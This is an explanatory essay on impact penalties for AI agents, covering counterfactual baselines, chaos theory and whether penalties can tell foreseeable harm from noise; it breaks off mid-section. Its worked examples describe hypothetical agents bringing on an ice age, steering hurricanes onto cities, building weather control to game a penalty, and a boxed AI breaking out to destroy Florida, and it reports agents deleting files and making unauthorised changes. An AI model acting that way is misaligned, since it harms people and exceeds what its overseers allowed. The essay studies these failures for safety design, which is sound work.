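# Impact penalties in a chaotic world: which counterfactual baseline to compare with, and whether foreseeable harm can be told from noise

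## Impact penalties and chaos: the background

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward, and it grows with the agent's effect on the world. It is meant to get the agent to do its job without disturbing much else. Measuring an effect requires a comparison, so every impact penalty needs a baseline: a reference state or course of events, such as the world in which the agent did nothing. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference from the baseline grows until the later details have nothing in common. If crossing a room changes which storms form next month, then nearly every action has a huge effect, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

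### What a task reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is the quickest. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact the agent didn't need for its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect by this definition, because the robot could have gone around it.

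If an agent's reward for moving boxes doesn't depend on whether a vase survives, saving even a little time is enough reason for it to break the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer would ideally write into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task is. Designers find the task part relatively easy to write, since the task is what they built the agent for. The part about the surroundings is harder because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Impact penalties replace this second part with a much cruder rule that penalizes any change. The justification is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

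This is only a rule of thumb, since curing a disease is a change too. The hope, as Naiff and Goel (2023) describe it in *Low-impact agency*, is that "change little" will be easier to build into a powerful AI than the full range of human values. They also concede that most changes at the level of atoms matter to nobody. Some human judgement about which changes count is therefore still needed.

Current AI systems still sometimes complete a task while changing things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also made a change that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request was to cancel one. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where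 the benchmark counted any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, and an unauthorised change may well be harmless. Other changes are clearly harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 39% of them involved deletion, in some cases of entire drives. The collection shows that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs per use.

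### States, rewards and the penalty formula

Researchers usually state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. At each time step the world is in some state, s, which includes facts such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action, a, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. One action, the no-op, stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

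A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The agent receives a reward, r, at each step, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the same reward now. When chance affects the outcome, the agent uses the expected value, which is the average of the discounted totals over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

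In this notation Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that the action led to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between them into a number. A simple d could be a distance between descriptions of the two states. More elaborate measures, such as relative reachability and attainable utility, depend on what the agent could still bring about from each state. The weight β sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

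Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. In an invented example, the detour around the vase loses 1 point of reward, the omelette earns 50, and d is 0.2 for either a broken vase or broken eggs. Breaking the vase saves 1 point but incurs a penalty of 0.2β, so the agent takes the detour if β is above 5. Making the omelette earns 50 points and incurs the same penalty, so the agent cooks if β is below 250. Any β between 5 and 250 therefore gives the behaviour people want in both cases. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint. Designers have mostly fixed β in advance, though *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent runs.

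The vase example works only because the detour has a d close to zero. If both routes across the room had the same d, the penalty would cancel out of the comparison, and no value of β would make the agent avoid the vase.

The remaining choice is which baseline to use. The literature has three main candidates, each with a different flaw. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good work, and that an agent that matched an inaction baseline perfectly might have done nothing useful.

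Both inaction baselines describe worlds that never come about, so the agent has to predict them. It can do this with a perfect model in a small simulated grid. But Lindner and colleagues note that many environments are chaotic, and in these even a trivial action eventually leads to a fundamentally different world from the one that would have existed without it.

### How small differences grow

In 1961, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered by accident how sensitive a weather model can be to small changes in its starting values. He repeated a run of a computer model but entered one of its dozen variables as .506 instead of .506127, a change of about one part in four thousand, and got a dramatically different forecast (Campbell 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*). When people refer to the discovery of chaos, they usually mean Lorenz's 1963 paper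 on a model with just three equations.

The butterfly image came later, from the title of a 1972 talk about whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) traces that talk to separate work from 1969 on flows with many scales of motion, where better measurement may not extend the forecast past a fixed limit. In the 1963 model, better measurement always extends the forecast, and the example below has this milder kind of unpredictability.

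According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a chaotic system follows deterministic, nonlinear rules, its behaviour does not repeat, and nearby starting points move apart exponentially fast. The logistic map has all these properties, though its rule is one line of arithmetic. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then applies the same rule to each result. From 0.3 the next values are 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879.

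A second copy starts a tiny distance from 0.3. Each step multiplies the gap between the copies by the steepness of the curve at the current x, which is |4(1 − 2x)|.

| Step | x before the step | Factor for this step | Gap as a multiple of the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.8400 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 0.5376 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.9943 | 3.95 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 3.82 | 19.8 |
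| 6 | 0.0879 | 3.30 | 65.2 |

The gap grows unevenly and even shrinks on the third step, but after six steps it is 65 times its original size, close to the 64 that six doublings would give. A single step can multiply the gap by anything from 0 to 4, so such a close match over a short run is partly luck. *On a generalization of the logistic map* (Poulin and Touchette, 2008) gives the average logarithmic growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent, as ln 2 for almost every starting point, so over a long run the gap does double per step on average.

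A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. If x = sin²(πθ), then one step of the map doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit of θ one place to the left and removes the leading digit. Each step removes another digit, so by step 33 x depends on digits of the starting θ that no ordinary measurement would have included.

The prediction horizon, the time after which a small initial uncertainty has grown too large for detailed forecasts, follows from the same doubling. A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches the size of the whole interval when 10⁻¹⁰ × 2ⁿ = 1, so n is log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 steps. Improving the measurement a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹³, moves the horizon to about 43 steps, and the next thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. A forecaster who needs x to within 0.01 has a shorter horizon, about 27 steps from a gap of 10⁻¹⁰.

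Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, checked this arithmetic on a computer. Their formula gives about 3.32 steps for each decimal digit of precision. With 500 digits and a tolerance of 0.01, it put the horizon at step 1,654, and step-by-step calculation went wrong at step 1,656. The exact solution of the map, which gives any later step without computing the ones between, lasted until step 1,659. It hardly helps because it also multiplies the rounding error in the starting value by 2ⁿ.

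### Stable statistics, and two things chaos is not

Although single paths of the logistic map become unpredictable, its long-run statistics are steady. From almost any starting point, the share of time x spends in each range settles to the value given by the arcsine distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). The density is highest near 0 and 1, so over a long run a path spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Two paths that start 10⁻¹⁰ apart are in unrelated places by about step 40, but both still match these percentages over a long run.

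The same holds for many starting points at once. If we draw a million points from the arcsine distribution and apply the map to each, nearly all of them move, but the histogram stays the same apart from sampling noise. A forecaster who cannot predict x at step 1,000 can therefore still put the chance that it is below 0.1 at about one in five. Changing the starting point by 10⁻¹⁰ gives no reason to revise that figure.

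No chance is involved at any step, although the result can look random. Two copies of the map that start at exactly the same number always produce the same values. Angelidis and colleagues followed a path for 10,000 steps and kept the error below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ throughout, by starting from an exact fraction and doing the repeated steps in fractions on a simpler, equivalent map. Prediction fails in practice because nobody knows the starting state of a real system exactly.

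A deterministic system can look random when an observer discards detail. Someone who records only whether x is above or below one half gets a sequence with the statistics of fair coin tosses, though a fixed rule produced every entry. Describing a system by a few chosen features and ignoring the rest is called coarse-graining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the resulting randomness as a matter of the observer's knowledge, since the underlying equations are still deterministic.

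Chaos also requires more than growing differences. Under the rule x → 1.1x, two nearby numbers move apart exponentially, but both grow toward infinity and it is easy to predict roughly where they will be. The logistic map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and then folds it back on itself, so all paths stay within the interval and keep mixing.

Chaos is also different from irreversibility. The distinction matters because several impact penalties count irreversible changes. A vase that falls on a stone floor breaks even if the robot hits it slightly faster, so the result is permanent but predictable. Three bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic, but Newton's equations work equally well backwards in time, so the laws of motion allow the system to retrace its path. Reversibility in principle is little use to an agent, though. A robot that has crossed the room cannot restore the weather that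 would otherwise have come, just as it cannot mend the vase, so a penalty on irreversible changes alone does not automatically exclude changes to the weather.

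## The butterfly-effect objection, premise by premise

The butterfly-effect objection is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly every action perturbs a chaotic system.
2. The perturbation grows until large-scale facts differ, including which people are born.
3. A penalty on difference from the baseline therefore charges nearly every action about the same.
4. A charge that is the same for all actions cannot guide choice.

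If the whole argument holds, an impact penalty is useless outside small simulations. Hardly anyone disputes that actions perturb chaotic systems, and the last step is close to arithmetic. Most defenders of impact penalties instead deny that every action must receive the same penalty, usually by changing what the penalty compares.

### From a warm computer to a different child

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein describe the fundamental challenge for the whole approach: anything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and the differences compound over time. A running computer gives off heat, which moves air in the atmosphere, a chaotic system. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) covers other possible examples. Markets and large food webs are probably chaotic to some extent, and traffic may be. Neurons are chaotic in some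 conditions, and small differences between them then typically grow almost threefold in under a second. Convection in the Earth's mantle might also be chaotic, but probably on a timescale of 100,000 years or more. The objection requires only one fast chaotic system that the agent can affect, and nearly any agent can affect the weather.

The premise is false in many of the small worlds where researchers test impact penalties. Krakovna and colleagues use a grid with a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action, whatever the action is. A step to the side doesn't affect the belt, so good results in such a grid are not evidence that a penalty would work in a chaotic world.

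The word "nearly" in the first premise also matters. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving around, from atypical ones, such as firing an onboard weapon. If only firing weapons disturbed the weather, a penalty that deterred every shot would hardly interfere with ordinary work, but moving around disturbs the weather too.

To show how a small perturbation grows, Naiff and Goel describe a chain of events that starts with a lifted finger. The finger alters the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and the child has different genes, so history has a different person in it from then on. Naiff and Goel point out that moral philosophy has the same difficulty, which philosophers call cluelessness. If every act changes who will exist, it is hard to see how anyone could know whether an act's total consequences are good.

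But not every large-scale fact changes. When lifting a finger changes which day it rains next month, the century's average rainfall may stay the same, like the long-run statistics of the logistic map. If designers describe the atmosphere only by its long-run averages, most of the difference disappears.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The weather on a given day is a fairly coarse feature, but it is still sensitive to small perturbations. An advanced agent might also change its description of the world to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control how fine that description is. Births are also a problem for coarse-graining. A small perturbation may barely change the number of children born next year, but it will change which children are born, and any description that people would recognise as their own treats that as a difference.

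### Two ways to reach the maximum

Whether the penalty is the same for every action depends on the deviation measure, d. This measure can saturate in two ways, only one of which involves chaos.

Suppose d counts how many variables an action affects at all. A thumb twitch changes the thumb's gravitational pull on distant atoms very slightly, and even a decision inside a computer moves electrons. Given time, every action affects every variable within reach, so every action gets the maximum count. Measuring how much each variable changes fixes this, because the thumb's effect on a distant star then adds almost nothing.

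This remedy fails in a chaotic system because small changes become large ones, which hides the size of the original act. The logistic map shows how. If one copy is nudged and another is left alone, the gap between them grows, while it is small, at an average rate of one doubling per step. At that rate, five steps turn a nudge of 10⁻¹⁰ into a gap of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a nudge of 10⁻³ into a gap of about 0.03, so the penalty still reflects that one nudge was ten million times larger. After 50 steps, neither nudged copy has any useful relation to the copy left alone, and the average gap over many starting points is 4/π², or about 0.41, for both nudges.

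A penalty that looked only five steps ahead would avoid this but miss harm that arrives later. Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects. If the rollouts run far past the prediction horizon and d compares individual futures, the penalty saturates.

One way to deny the third premise is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual futures, since a tiny act can change every individual future and still leave the probabilities almost unchanged. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduces a test environment with chaotic dynamics and rejects a single inaction state as the baseline in such environments. It instead compares the distribution of outcomes when the agent acts with the distribution when it does not. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose comparing probabilities.

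Alex Turner goes further in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, saying that "how different are these world states?" is the wrong question, though Turner admits to having started from it too. Under attainable utility, the measure Turner helped develop, two worlds with entirely different weather might score the same, as long as the agent could do equally well in both.

### When a better world model breaks the penalty

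The agent has to compute the penalty from its own predictions, so the penalty depends on what its model of the world contains. A robot whose model includes rooms, boxes and vases but no air would predict small, local effects for most of its actions, and the penalty would steer it around the vase as the designers hoped. If the robot later acquired a detailed model of physics, the same formula would give nearly the maximum penalty for every action.

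This failure is worrying because tests don't reveal it. The agent appears careful while it is simple, and the penalty may stop working only after the agent has become too capable to switch off. Naiff and Goel worry more generally that the concept of low impact will stop matching what people mean by it when the agent's world model changes, and in 2023 they knew of little work on the problem.

Lindner and colleagues accept that the problem gets worse for agents that predict in more detail, for example with a powerful physics engine. But they reject keeping the agent's model crude as a solution, because an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein see some benefit in the limits that an agent's predictions have anyway. An agent that cannot predict a chaotic outcome will give it about the same probability whether or not the agent acts, which helps to separate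 the agent's accidental effects from its deliberate ones. That benefit depends on comparing probabilities, and it shrinks as the agent's forecasts improve.

### Cooling a data centre

Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects 14 situations and describes how a low-impact AI should behave in each, though Filan is unsure of the right answer in a few. Filan wanted to keep attention on the behaviour people want rather than on which principle looks most elegant. Two of the situations concern chaos, and in both an AI must cool a data centre.

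In Chaotic Weather, the AI can do nothing, cool the building normally, or bring on a new ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age change the positions and momenta of air molecules by the same amount. In Chaotic Hurricanes, normal cooling causes some hurricanes that hit uninhabited land of little economic value, and prevents others. The AI's drastic alternative is to engulf industrial nations in hurricanes so that they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases that make the building harder to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same.

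The right choice in both tests is to cool the building normally. Any proposed impact penalty has to produce this result without ruling out ordinary work.

A saturated penalty fails in a way known as chaotic permissiveness. If switching on a fan already moves the air molecules as far from the baseline as the measure can register, the penalty is no higher when the agent moves them into a hurricane over a chosen city. The penalty therefore does not deter an agent that learns to steer the weather from doing so.

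A coarser description is enough for Chaotic Weather. Filan suggests ignoring the momentum of individual molecules and tracking averages over regions, which an ice age would change and normal cooling would not. Chaotic Hurricanes is harder. A global count of hurricanes does not distinguish the options, so the penalty has to depend on where the storms go. But normal cooling also changes where they go, so a penalty that compared two individual futures storm by storm would be high for both options. A penalty on damage to inhabited places would distinguish the options, but it builds in a judgement about which places matter. Comparing probabilities might also work, because normal cooling doesn't make the storms more likely to strike industrial nations.

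### Inaction, no restraint, or control of the weather

An agent's choice under a saturated penalty depends on β and on whether the no-op incurs the penalty too. In an invented example, cooling the building normally earns 10 points, cooling it by causing an ice age earns 12, and doing nothing earns 0. Both ways of cooling have d = 1.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline the no-op incurs no penalty, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this as one reason for choosing that baseline. The totals are 10 − β for normal cooling, 12 − β for the ice age and 0 for doing nothing. No value of β makes the agent cool the building normally. It does nothing if β is above 12, and if β is below 12 it brings on the ice age, as it would with no penalty.

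This is a problem for the obvious way of setting β, which is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the first thing the agent does is cause the ice age. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times without effect, and then see the agent go straight from inaction to danger on the next step.

The two values of d don't have to be equal for this to happen. If normal cooling has d = 0.95 and the ice age has d = 1, the agent prefers normal cooling to the ice age only when β is above 40, but prefers normal cooling to doing nothing only when β is below about 10.5, so no β works. When doing nothing earns no reward and no penalty, a workable β exists only if the harmful option's d exceeds the harmless option's by a larger percentage than its reward does, which here means by more than 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) similarly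 says in *Safe impact measure* that a safe measure must catch every change people might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no strategy stands out as low-impact.

The result is different if the no-op also incurs the penalty. Under the starting-state baseline it does, because the weather changes whether or not the agent acts. Doing nothing then gives 0 − β, so β cancels out of every comparison and the agent chooses the ice age however large β is. The same problem arises under the initial inaction baseline once the agent has acted. A large β may keep the agent from ever acting, but after a first action has made the weather diverge, doing nothing won't return it to the baseline, so the no-op incurs the penalty too.

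So far, the agent could reduce d only by doing nothing, and only in some cases. If it could hold the weather close to the baseline, it might try to. Suppose a weather-control system lowers the agent's score by 5 points and reduces d to 0.2. When the no-op incurs the full penalty, normal cooling with weather control scores 5 − 0.2β, which beats the ice age's 12 − β once β is above 8.75. A designer who raised β above that value to be cautious would then push the agent to control the weather.

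An agent that plans across several jobs can gain from controlling the weather even when the no-op incurs no penalty. At β = 20, a single cooling job isn't worth doing. But suppose the agent builds a weather-control system at a one-time loss of 25 points (5 for the system and 20 for the disturbance of building it). Each later cooling job then has d = 0.2 and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points, so the agent is ahead after five jobs. This calculation shows only an incentive, since nobody can hold the weather to a chosen course today. AI Impacts notes that doing so would take daily adjustments to counter the growing uncertainty.

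### Krakovna's three worries and Filan's doubt

People often use "the butterfly effect" for several problems at once. In 2019 Victoria Krakovna separated three of them, and she was most concerned about irrelevant factors. In the real world, air currents, waste heat and the positions of molecules could dominate the penalty, although nobody cares about them. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would avoid some of this, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room.

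The effects Krakovna calls butterfly effects are different because they do matter to people but are hard to predict. For example, taking another route to work may change who is born. People cope by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. An AI that followed the same rule might cause butterfly effects deliberately, since it wouldn't be held responsible for them. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent models its effects, which would make it less useful.

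Krakovna's last worry, the chaotic world, concerns reversibility. Every action, including inaction, leads to a branch of history from which the states in other branches cannot be reached, so no agent can preserve reversibility in that sense. She thought an agent could still preserve options. Breaking a vase makes it harder to have vases around, even if no state with the vase broken matches any state with it intact. She expected this kind of chaos to stop being a problem if designers could find a good set of goals for measuring options, one that irrelevant factors did not dominate.

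Filan's own doubt is whether impact penalties would save any work. Turning on a computer that does something important changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. Filan argues that a penalty could ignore the unimportant changes only if it used a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. Getting that description would probably take as much human input as value learning, which means teaching an AI what people value, and anyone who had managed it could use value learning directly instead of a penalty. Filan called this more an impression than a belief.

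Krakovna's standard is easier to meet. In her view, an impact penalty can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. She pointed to a method that learns something like an impact penalty from the agent's starting state alone, since the way people have arranged that state gives some information about what they want left alone.

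## Comparing single futures or comparing probabilities

The size of an act's penalty in a chaotic world depends on whether the designer compares single futures or probabilities. In a realised comparison, the designer measures the distance between a future with the action and a future without it, then averages that distance over everything that might happen. In a probability comparison, the designer first works out how likely each outcome is with and without the action, then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The order of these steps makes no difference if the world is fully predictable, but under chaos the two methods can rank a harmless act and an attack in opposite ways.

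### A storm and ten coasts

Suppose a hurricane will hit exactly one of ten coasts, each with probability 0.1. An agent cools a data centre, and the waste heat changes which coast the storm reaches. Nobody can predict how, so each coast still has a 0.1 probability of being hit.

For a realised comparison, we draw one future with the air conditioning on and an independent one with it off, and score 1 if the storm hits different coasts. The draws agree with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the expected penalty is 0.9. Suppose the agent learns to steer storms and aims this one at coast 3. The storm hits coast 3 in the baseline draw with probability 0.1, so the expected penalty for attacking a coast is also 0.9, the same as for running the air conditioning.

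A probability comparison needs a measure of distance between sets of probabilities. A common one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. For harmless cooling, every difference is 0, so the distance is 0. For the aimed storm, the probability for coast 3 rises by 0.9 and those for the other nine coasts fall by 0.1 each, so the distance is half of 1.8, or 0.9. If the agent can only raise the probability for coast 3 from 0.1 to 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The realised comparison gives 0.9 in that case too.

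The realised comparison does even worse when the coasts are not equally exposed. Suppose coast 3 normally takes 55% of storms and the other nine take 5% each. Two independent futures send a storm to different coasts with probability 0.675, which is the penalty for harmless cooling. If an agent sends every storm to coast 3, the result differs from the baseline with probability only 0.45. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by aiming storms at the coast that already gets the most. The total variation distance is 0 for the cooling and 0.45 for the aimed storms.

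In a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the agent should estimate the probability of an outcome with the AI, estimate it again without the AI, and only then subtract. If the agent estimates the difference directly, chaos distorts the result, because an agent that expects to move a hurricane knows the difference is large even when it has no idea where the hurricane will go.

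Some formulas still use the order Armstrong warned against. Arbital's *Low impact* sets the penalty in proportion to the expected distance between the outcome of a policy and the outcome of doing nothing, and then lists the trouble this causes with the weather. Naiff and Goel describe a state s by a list of numerical features, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and give as an example the measure

D = E[ maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)| ]

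where s′ is the baseline state and E is the expected value. If φᵢ is 1 when the storm hits coast i and 0 otherwise, this gives 0.9 for both the cooling and the strike. Naiff and Goel say themselves that a measure should count only impact that the agent can predict, and their framework allows other distances. Moving the expectation inside, to maxᵢ |E φᵢ(s) − E φᵢ(s′)|, gives 0 for the cooling and 0.9 for the strike.

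### Why averages can miss control

The logistic map shows that comparing expected values is not always enough. Two unrelated long-run values differ by 4/π², or about 0.41, on average. This follows from writing each value as (1 − cos φ)/2, where the angle φ is equally likely to take any value. The gap is then |sin a| × |sin b|, where a is half the sum of the two angles and b is half their difference, and each factor averages 2/π. But both values have a mean of 0.5, so comparing means gives a harmless nudge a penalty of 0.

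Suppose an agent that can correct the map after every step holds x at 0.5. The average distance between 0.5 and an uncontrolled value is 1/π, or about 0.32. A realised comparison therefore gives a lower penalty for complete control than for a harmless nudge. Comparing means also fails to detect the control, because the controlled and uncontrolled values both average 0.5. The designer has to compare whole distributions. If we divide the interval into ten equal bins, x is in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 about 6% of the time without control and all of the time with it, so the total variation distance is about 0.94.

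Whole distributions are harder to estimate than means. If an agent simulates the ten coasts 100 times with the cooling and 100 times without it, sampling error alone will produce an apparent total variation distance averaging about 0.17. With 10,000 simulations of each kind, the average falls to about 0.017. This error matters little when the agent is comparing air conditioning with a hurricane strike, but it could hide a small change in the probabilities.

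### Giving both futures the same luck

Simulations usually generate chance events from a random seed, a number that fixes every random draw in advance. A designer might run both futures from the same seed, so that any difference between them must come from the agent. This works well for a lottery that the agent doesn't interact with, because the winning numbers are the same in both futures. With separate seeds the numbers would differ, and the agent would be penalized for the difference.

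It works badly for the weather. If the agent takes the no-op, both runs are identical and the penalty is 0. Any other action, however slight, makes the runs start a tiny distance apart, and beyond the prediction horizon they are no more alike than two independent draws.

| Agent's action | Separate seeds | Shared seed | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless cooling | 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0 |
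| Aiming the storm | 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0.9 |

With separate seeds, every option gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the seed is shared, only the no-op avoids the penalty, and lowering the penalty weight β makes the agent switch directly from inaction to the most rewarding plan, as in the data-centre example.

The total variation distance is the lowest probability of disagreement we can get by pairing futures with baseline futures. Sharing a seed is one way to pair them, but chaos makes it a poor one. For harmless cooling, we can instead pair each future in which the storm hits coast 1 with a baseline future in which it also hits coast 1, and do the same for the other coasts, so that no pair disagrees. For the aimed storm, no pairing can make more than a tenth of the futures match.

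Outside a simulator, the agent doesn't have the seed either. It would have to infer from its observations which chance events took place, then replay them with its own action changed. This is the standard way to compute counterfactuals in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, where a model computes each variable from its causes and a noise term. The reasoner infers the noise terms and keeps them fixed when changing the action.

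In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this method on two chaotic models, Lorenz's three-equation weather model and the Rössler system, and on logistic growth. Logistic growth is a population curve that levels off, and unlike the logistic map it isn't chaotic. They simulated each system with random disturbances, made the observations imprecise, and used an algorithm to estimate the hidden states and the system's parameters from these observations. Whatever the equations could not account for became the inferred noise. They then moved one coordinate of the starting point by 0.0001 in the chaotic systems, or changed the starting population from 10 to 20 in logistic growth, and reran the equations with that noise.

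In the Lorenz model, the rerun departed from the reference path at around step 500 with the true parameters, around step 300 with estimated parameters, and around step 10 with parameters drawn at random from the plausible range. The algorithm's reconstruction of what had actually happened stayed accurate throughout. In the logistic growth model, the reruns stayed close to the reference path when the parameters were exact or slightly wrong. With randomly drawn parameters they spread out, but the system still settled down by about step 1,000.

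The 500-step figure partly reflects the choice of reference path. Aalaila and colleagues computed that path without noise but included the inferred noise in the reruns, so the paths would have separated even if the inference had been perfect. The fall from 500 steps to 10 is stronger evidence, because only the parameters changed. An agent could pass every test of how well it tracks the real world and still be unable to reconstruct the particular future it prevented. However, the experiments measured the error between individual paths, and comparing probabilities doesn't require reconstructing an individual path.

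### Does a sneeze change the odds of a hurricane?

The ten-coast example assumed that harmless cooling does not change the probabilities. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about whether that is true. Yudkowsky imagined a boxed AI that answers a question about a computer program. The answer makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can, to return the world to its original course.

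Christiano replied that the sneeze may determine whether there is a hurricane without changing its probability. For example, if a hurricane formed whenever an odd number of a million small events happened, changing any one event would create or prevent the hurricane. But a forecaster who was unsure about the other events would learn almost nothing about the hurricane from the sneeze.

If the events are independent and the forecaster has a probability p of being wrong about each of n other events, then changing one known event, such as the sneeze, shifts the hurricane's probability by (1 − 2p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 other events, the shift is about 0.82. With a million other events, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, even though the forecaster is just as well informed about each event.

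Real hurricanes don't depend on whether a count is odd or even. Christiano thought the argument needed only that hurricanes be sensitive enough to many different inputs, and added that many chaotic systems settle into the same long-run distribution even after quite large changes. Another commenter objected that this "background probability" only reflects the forecaster's ignorance, because the atmosphere has one actual state, from which the sneeze either does or doesn't prevent the hurricane. That is correct, but Armstrong's penalty is calculated from the AI's own beliefs, so a probability that reflects the AI's ignorance is the relevant one.

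The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which the AI can foresee that its answer to the question about the program will also prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Yudkowsky thought a single predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the proposal, because the AI would do anything it could to cancel it. But this example no longer involves chaos. A probability comparison correctly counts the new technology as a large effect, and the danger comes from what the AI does to reduce the penalty. Christiano has the better argument on the narrower question of whether unpredictable weather changes must count as impact.

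Philosophers also ask whether the butterfly causes the tornado. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the butterfly effect by comparing two single futures, one in our world and one in an otherwise identical world that lacks the butterfly and, as a result, the tornado. Park argues in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the tornado can depend on the butterfly in this sense even though the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability.

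Park's argument uses a property called mixing. A drop of ink in a glass of water ends up evenly spread wherever it starts. Similarly, if we follow the weather forward from all the slightly different ways a butterfly could flap its wings, the resulting states eventually spread over everything the weather can do. In symbols, P(B at time t | A at time 0) approaches P(B) as t grows, where A is an early event such as the flap and B is a later one such as the tornado. Starting from all the ways of not flapping leads to the same spread. The equality is exact only in the limit of infinite time, but Park expects the difference to become negligible sooner.

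The tornado still depends on the flap. Without the flap, the weather would in effect have been drawn again at random, and a tornado at a given place and time is so unlikely that this one would almost certainly not have occurred. A probability comparison gives 0 for the flap. It also gives 0 for a sneeze in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas, but in that case the reason is that no way of sneezing could have stopped the tornado in time.

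Park finds that theories of causation differ on whether a butterfly's flap can cause a tornado. It can't if a cause must raise the probability of its effect. It can under a lightly modified version of David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which an effect is something that would not have happened without its cause. Lewis's later theory, based on how changes in one event alter another, connects nearly every weather event to nearly every event in the distant past. Park concludes that our ordinary concept of causation doesn't settle the matter, because people developed it for things they can control.

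An impact penalty is meant to change which action the agent chooses, and an agent can't choose an action for the sake of a result that it considers equally likely whether or not it takes that action. Penalizing such results would therefore deter no bad plans. The argument fails for an agent that knows the precise state of the atmosphere, because each probability is then 0 or 1, and comparing probabilities gives the same answer as comparing single futures. Such precision would take a great deal of knowledge. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. By their 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has noticeably changed where they meet.

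### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein turned the idea of comparing probabilities into several formulas. In their notation, X is the event that the AI is turned on, ¬X is the event that it never is, and R is the penalty.

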